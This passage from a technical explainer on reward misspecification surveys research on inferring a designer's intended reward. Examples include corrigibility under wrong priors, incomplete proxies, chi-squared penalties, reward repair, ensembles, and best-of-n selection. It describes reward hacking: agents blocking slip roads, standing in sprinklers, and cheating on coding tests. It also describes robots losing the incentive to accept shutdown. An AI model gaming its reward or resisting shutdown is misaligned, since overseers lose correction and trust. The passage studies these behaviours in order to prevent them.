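A robot with a sound prior and an accurate model of people would rarely be this confident and wrong. When it did overrule someone, she would usually be the one who had made the mistake, and a robot that always obeyed would do worse by her own standards. The objection therefore matters most when the prior or the model is wrong. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives examples in which an error in the robot's set of possible rewards removes its incentive to follow a shutdown command.

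A more practical answer is to keep the robot learning. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) suggests that the genie in the story of King Midas could have asked whether the king really wanted even his food to turn to gold. He argues that preferences are too complicated to collect in advance, so a system should continue to learn about them as it acts, especially when uncertainty about the reward creates a large risk. A robot that encounters something new, such as lava, is far from fully updated and still has questions to ask. But this protects people only while the robot recognises that it is uncertain, because it won't ask about a preference it is already sure of.

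Designers can also make it harder for the robot to become so sure. They can have it allow for shared habits, as in the example where the odds never rose above 20 to 1. They can also have it treat repeated surprises as a sign that its model is wrong, and keep some probability for rewards that nobody has listed. All three measures make the robot ask more often, even when it is already right. They also require somebody to have anticipated the general kind of error, if not the particular one.

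Carey argues that a shutdown command should be guaranteed to work even if the robot's prior and its set of possible rewards are wrong, perhaps by relying only on one small component that engineers have verified. He also describes difficulties with simple ways of building this guarantee into an agent that learns values. Such a robot would stop even when the person giving the command was mistaken. Its designers would have to accept this drawback because they could not be sure that its model of them was right.

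## Correcting proxies that mislead in training, including learned reward models

Inverse reward design allows for mistakes in the designer's proxy, but it assumes that the proxy led to roughly the behaviour she wanted in training. Some proxies fail even in training. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated motorway where a few self-driving cars share the road with many human drivers. The designer wants to shorten everyone's journey, so she rewards a high average speed. The self-driving cars learn to block a slip road. Traffic already on the motorway then moves quickly, while the drivers behind the blockage wait indefinitely.

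The cars did this in the environment she wrote the proxy for. A robot that assumed she had seen and approved the result would infer that she doesn't mind long waits on slip roads.

### What an incomplete proxy can cost

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when optimising an incomplete proxy leaves the designer worse off than at the start. In their model, several attributes describe the world, and the designer wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Her proxy rewards some attributes and omits at least one.

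Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and her true utility is the sum of these four quantities. Suppose that none of them can fall below zero, that their squares can add up to at most 100, and that her proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The table shows what happens as the system optimises this proxy.

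| Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first because the system starts with very little revenue or engagement. After the halfway point, each further gain in revenue or engagement is worth less than the diversity and well-being lost to achieve it.

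The final loss is small here because the neglected attributes stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as one likes under two conditions:

- For any level of utility, the possible states that reach this level lie within a bounded region. If the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is therefore either impossible or worse than that level.
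- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designer included and however the robot optimises them. The first condition holds, for example, if each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility, relative to the resources it uses, than the unit before. It fails if the trade-off never gets worse, as when revenue and diversity always trade one for one and she values them equally. The system can then convert all the diversity into revenue without any loss to her.

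The robot in this model does harm by optimising for longer, without ever entering an unfamiliar environment. A designer who stopped watching when true utility reached 20 would have been right to approve of what she saw. If a second robot used inverse reward design and assumed she had watched to the end, it would infer that she was content with no diversity.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to have the robot leave every attribute outside the proxy unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. This can be very restrictive. In the example, the system couldn't improve anything, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units and the remaining 2 are already divided optimally between the other two attributes.

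The other remedy is for the designer to keep changing the proxy. This is not guaranteed to work if the robot can waste resources, since the robot could destroy much of the diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before she changes the proxy. The two remedies work better together. She rewards only the attribute she would most like to increase and the one she could most easily spare, and the robot holds the others constant. In the example, she could start with revenue and diversity, and revenue would rise from 1 to 5 while diversity fell from 7 to 5. She could then do the same with engagement and well-being, and reach the maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure leads to the best possible state if her utility and the resource limit have suitably smooth, curved shapes. The procedure requires her to know what she currently values most, and the robot to leave alone many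 things that nobody has listed.

### How much the designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that a fixed proxy is dangerous for a different reason: the amount of information it would have to contain. In the paper's model, the agent knows its environment and chooses the policy that maximizes proxy reward, which depends only on the outcome.

The paper contrasts two kinds of ignorance. If a humanoid robot runs on a random policy, it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. If a superintelligent robot competently pursues a random reward function, it may rearrange the world into something of no value to anyone. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two levels. Its main theorem is

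I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here I(r*; r̂) is the information, in bits, that the proxy r̂ contains about the true reward r*. V† is the safety threshold. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward that the agent would earn with the best reward function anyone could choose without knowing the designer's wishes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins that land heads with these probabilities. For any single outcome, p is at least the probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring it about.

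The paper also works through a simple case in which the σ̄ term drops out. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the agent has to reach a safe one 90% of the time, and each outcome is attainable in only one environment in a million. D is then about 8.5 bits, so the proxy has to contain at least 8.5 million bits about the true reward. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, so she needs a list of safe ones long enough to cover almost every case. For a realistic coding agent, the paper suggests that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

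The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't learn anything about one outcome from another. An extended version allows groups of outcomes with the same reward, but the groups are still independent of each other. Human preferences have much more structure. Someone who says she doesn't want to be injured has ruled out an enormous number of outcomes in one sentence. The paper leaves other forms of generalisation to future work, and its estimates of the information needed could be far too high if agents generalise well.

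The factor of a million also depends on the paper's assumption that the designer writes her proxy without regard to the environment. If she wrote it for one training environment, as in inverse reward design, and the agent stayed there, the factor would disappear, because she would only have to single out a safe outcome among those attainable in that environment. If the agent goes elsewhere, inverse reward design can't supply the information missing from the proxy, but it does leave the agent uncertain about that information.

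The paper's remedy is to limit how hard the agent optimises. The paper proves that even a proxy with very little information can lead to better results than the best uninformed policy, if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to uninformed policies. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, but not how to find them.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues base a training method on this kind of limit. They start from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, and define a proxy as a reward function that correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. They call the proxy *hackable* if optimising it yields less true reward than the base policy does.

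The base policy is similar to the training environment in inverse reward design, since both stand for what the designer had in mind. Inverse reward design assumes that she chose the proxy for the behaviour it produces when a robot optimises it. Laidlaw and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the proxy tracks her wishes during ordinary behaviour, so average speed qualifies even though optimising it leads to a blocked slip road.

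They prove a lower bound on how much a new policy improves on the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards. χ², the *chi-squared divergence*, measures how far the new policy's distribution of states and actions is from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

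The method therefore maximises the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The usual penalty in RLHF instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it compares the probabilities of actions rather than those of the situations they lead to.

The chi-squared penalty grows much faster than the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty when the new policy favours behaviour that is rare under the base policy. Suppose the new policy spends half its time in a state that the base policy visits 1% of the time. The KL divergence is then about 1.6 and √χ² is about 4.9. If the base policy visits that state only 0.01% of the time, these rise to about 3.9 and 50.

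Comparing situations matters because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes almost the same actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five settings. In the tomato grid, a robot should water plants, but its proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, which makes every plant look watered. The chatbot setting uses a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table shows the median true reward over five runs; higher is better.

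| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Usual penalty | Chi-squared, states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

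Without a penalty, every proxy led to much worse results than the base policy. The chi-squared penalty prevented this in all five settings, and it recovered most of the possible gain in the insulin task but very little in the pandemic task. For the chatbot, each answer is a single action, so the two ways of measuring distance coincide. The chi-squared penalty had only a small advantage over the usual penalty in that setting.

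The table slightly overstates how well all the penalties would work in practice, because it shows each at the strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer wouldn't know that strength. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that the chi-squared penalty worked over a fairly wide range of strengths, so the designer might not need to set it precisely.

### Repairing the proxy with comparisons

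A penalty on distance leaves the faulty proxy as it is and prevents the agent from using much of it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to correct the proxy itself. They note that inverse reward design assumes a proxy that leads to near-optimal behaviour, and they want a method that works when it doesn't. Their method, *preference-based reward repair*, adds a correction g to each step's reward:

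repaired reward = proxy reward + g

The correction is a neural network that starts at zero. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Train an agent on the repaired reward.
2. Collect trajectories from this agent and from a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers.
3. Ask a person which trajectory she prefers in pairs that contain one of each.
4. Refit g to all the answers so far.

The reference policy serves as a contrast. If the agent's cars block the slip road and the reference cars merge normally, the person's choice between them exposes the fault directly.

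Suppose Alice's training environment now includes the lava route from the first example, which scores 18 under her proxy, while the dirt detour scores 14. She prefers the detour. With the usual exponential choice formula and β = 1, her proxy gives this choice a probability of 1.8%. The probability rises to 99.8% if we either take 10 points off the lava route or add 10 points to the detour, so we can't tell from her choice which correction is right.

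Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues break the tie by assuming that harmful proxies mostly err by rewarding something too highly. They minimise

E + λ₁ × G₁ + λ₂ × G₂

- E measures how poorly the repaired reward predicts the person's choices.
- G₁ is the average size of the squared corrections to trajectories in pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly.
- G₂ is the corresponding average for the preferred trajectory in pairs that it ranked wrongly.

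The last term penalizes adding points to the detour, so the method subtracts points from the lava route instead. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over time so that enough evidence can override the assumption.

The experiments compared the repair method with alternatives on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks. One alternative learned a reward from comparisons alone, another corrected the proxy in a simpler way, and a third used the penalties from Laidlaw and colleagues. In every task except traffic, the repair method beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin at some stage. After the first round of comparisons, no alternative beat it by a significant margin in any task. It was already well ahead after two corrections in three of the tasks, and in traffic it matched the method that learned from comparisons alone.

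It also did better than the reference policy in all four tasks, and it still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random. This is an advantage over a distance penalty, which makes the agent's performance depend on the quality of its reference policy. But unlike the penalty, the method needs new human judgements.

The method's new objective and its way of choosing trajectories both seem to matter. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used only the ordinary measure of prediction error, performance became less stable, and the repaired reward function assigned too much reward to poor actions by the reference policy. When they kept the new objective but chose trajectories another way, the method also lost most of its advantage, except in the traffic environment.

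The theory only partly covers the experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the repaired reward leads to a policy at least as good as the reference once the policy stops changing. The proof assumes that the person never makes a mistake and judges each trajectory by how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones. In the experiments, simulated people instead compared total rewards and made random errors. The results are averages over three runs. In the insulin task, much longer training on the repaired reward made performance worse.

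The method also produces a single reward function rather than a posterior. It learns a correction for lava if the agent drives into lava during training and a person sees it. If no trajectory contains lava, the comparisons don't determine that correction, and the agent has no measure of its uncertainty about it. Inverse reward design preserves uncertainty about lava but can misinterpret a proxy that failed in training. An agent could in principle use both methods by treating the proxy and the comparisons as separate evidence about one true reward and allowing for designers who had not yet seen the proxy fail.

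### When the proxy is a reward model

For language models trained with RLHF, the proxy is a *reward model*, the neural network that developers fit to people's choices between answers.

The counterpart of the training environment is therefore the set of prompts and answers that people compared. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that these answers usually come from an earlier version of the language model, trained on examples of good answers. A reward model that predicts well on such answers will correlate with the true reward on them. Further training then moves the language model towards answers that the earlier version would rarely have written, and the correlation can break down, as it did in the chatbot experiment. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on the large reward model that served as the true reward, because they found that a language model could exploit it too, given enough optimisation.

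Alice ran the robot and looked at the result, so her choice of proxy is evidence that the optimised behaviour was acceptable. The people who compared answers, however, never saw what a language model does when it optimises the reward model. Their choices are evidence about the answers they compared, and the reward model trained on those choices adds no further evidence. To infer what they intended, a system should go back to the choices and work out which reward functions would explain them.

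### What disagreement between models can detect

Developers can't compute an exact posterior over neural networks, so they often approximate it with an *ensemble*, several networks fitted separately to the same data. If the networks score an answer differently, the data probably don't determine its reward. For example, if five reward models score an answer in an unfamiliar style at 2, 9, 4, 7 and 3, a cautious system would give little weight to the average of 5.

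An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. If people consistently chose the longer of two answers, all five models may give a padded answer a score of 9. Their disagreement is then zero, and collecting more choices of the same kind makes the models even more certain. A designer's shared habit, or evaluators who see only part of what happened, can cause the same problem.

Agreement can also come from the way the networks learn. In the example with two terrain sensors, an exact posterior gives each sensor equal weight. Five networks with similar designs might all rely on the same sensor because its readings are easier to learn from. They would then agree about lava even though the evidence is inconclusive.

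*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) trains an agent using several estimates of each action's long-run value and several ratings of its reward. When the estimates differ from one another, or the ratings do, the agent gives that reward less weight. In grid worlds, this reduced incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with other methods. The agent also had almost no safety violations when Singha added 10% to 30% random noise to the ratings.

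These tests used grids and simulated walking robots, with simulated people giving the ratings, so the figure is not evidence about language models. The method explicitly assumes that the proxy's error is large only where uncertainty is large. Random noise in the ratings fits this assumption well because it makes the ratings disagree, but a shared bias violates it. Another weakness is that, once the agent has repeated a trick many times for high proxy reward, its estimates of the trick's long-run value under the proxy will probably agree closely, whether or not the designer wanted the trick.

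### Why errors among the best answers matter most

A language model can also exploit a reward model without further training. In *best-of-n* selection, it writes n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

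Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An answer's true quality equals its score up to 0.9, but every answer with a higher score is worthless. The averages are as follows.

| Answers to choose from | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Choosing from three answers helps, but when choosing from 20 the system nearly always picks a worthless one. If the worthless answers had been the lowest-scoring tenth, choosing from 20 would have given an average quality of 0.95.

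Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and some related methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point and sets the selection strength there. It needs some answers for which both the proxy reward and the true reward are known, so it can make better use of expensive judgements of true quality but can't replace them.

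Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, reach a similar conclusion about training. The standard method multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward / β), where β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the original model. With β = 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1 gains about 148 times as much weight as one with a reward of 0.5, so mistakes near the top of the reward range dominate the result. In their calculations, a proxy that ranked only the best 10% of answers correctly soon led to nearly optimal results, even if it misjudged all the others.

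To score the best answers more accurately, Zhang and colleagues used *rubrics*, which are lists of weighted criteria. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This reward is linear in the criteria, so anything not listed has a weight of zero. They had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, then compare two very good answers and add criteria that distinguished them.

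They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on these rewards and measured how often its answers beat those of a stronger version. On health questions, the initial rubrics led to a win rate of 21.7%. Refining them with one pair of good answers raised it to 22.4%, and using four varied pairs of excellent answers raised it to 34.4%. On finance questions, the corresponding win rates were 37.2%, 39.1% and 49.6%.

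Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers, so that the rubrics and the final judgement would follow the same standard. The win rates therefore show that better rubrics captured GPT-4.1's preferences more fully, but not that they captured a person's preferences. The score on a health benchmark with criteria from experts rose from 0.300 to 0.351, which gives some independent support.

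### Some errors are harmless or useful

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that the effect of an error also depends on how the language model learns. In the simplest version of their analysis, training changes the tendency to give an answer y at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the model's current average reward.

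Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer, worth 0.6, half the time. It gives the best answer, worth 1, 1% of the time, and its other answers are worth nothing. The average reward is 0.31. The mediocre answer gains at a rate of 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145, about 21 times faster than the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that a model can get stuck near such mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time.

If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0, the average drops to 0.01 and only the best answer gains probability, so the error speeds up learning. For the same reason, giving partial credit to half-correct answers can slow learning if the model produces them far more often than correct ones.

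Other errors make little difference, such as a wrong reward for an answer that still scores below the model's initial average. Shang and colleagues used these distinctions to design measures of a reward model's accuracy that count harmful errors more heavily. These measures usually predicted performance after training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the relationship was sometimes still weak.

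They also prove that an error on a very improbable answer has little effect. But the probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so an error that is harmless in a short run can matter in a long one, once the model has begun to find the answers it affects. The result therefore need not contradict Laidlaw and colleagues, who penalise rare behaviour most heavily.

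A designer who trains a language model to write programs may give half-correct programs no reward, yet still prefer them to programs that don't run. Her reward helps the model learn without describing what she values, like the thirst penalty in the grid experiment by Singh and colleagues. Inverse reward design can correctly infer her preferences from this reward only with an accurate model of how the language model learns.

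### Changing the prompt instead of the reward

*Inoculation prompting*, which researchers proposed in 2025, leaves the faulty reward in place. During training, developers tell the model that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, or ask for it outright. If a coding model can cheat on its tests, for example, they might tell it that its only task is to make the tests pass. They leave this instruction out after training. In the researchers' experiments, models trained with such instructions later showed less of the unwanted behaviour than models trained without them.

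A plausible explanation is that when the prompt asks the model to cheat, it can earn the reward by following instructions, so training puts less pressure on it to cheat without being asked.

Inoculation prompting changes what the model learns from a misleading reward, but it doesn't infer the intended reward. Someone has to suspect the loophole in advance to write the prompt. The model gets no estimate of what the developers wanted, so it has no basis for deciding when to ask them.

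### The full inference for a language model

None of these methods for language models carries out the full inference of inverse reward design, which would require training a separate language model on every reward function the developers could have chosen. That would take far too much compute.

An approximation may take less computation. The standard training method has a known solution, so one could store a large sample of answers from the original model and reweight them by exp(reward / β) for each candidate reward, much as Mindermann and colleagues reused stored trajectories. This would work only for light optimisation, because a heavily optimised model writes answers that would almost never appear in a sample from the original. It also does not settle which alternatives to include when the proxy is a network with billions of weights that no person chose individually.
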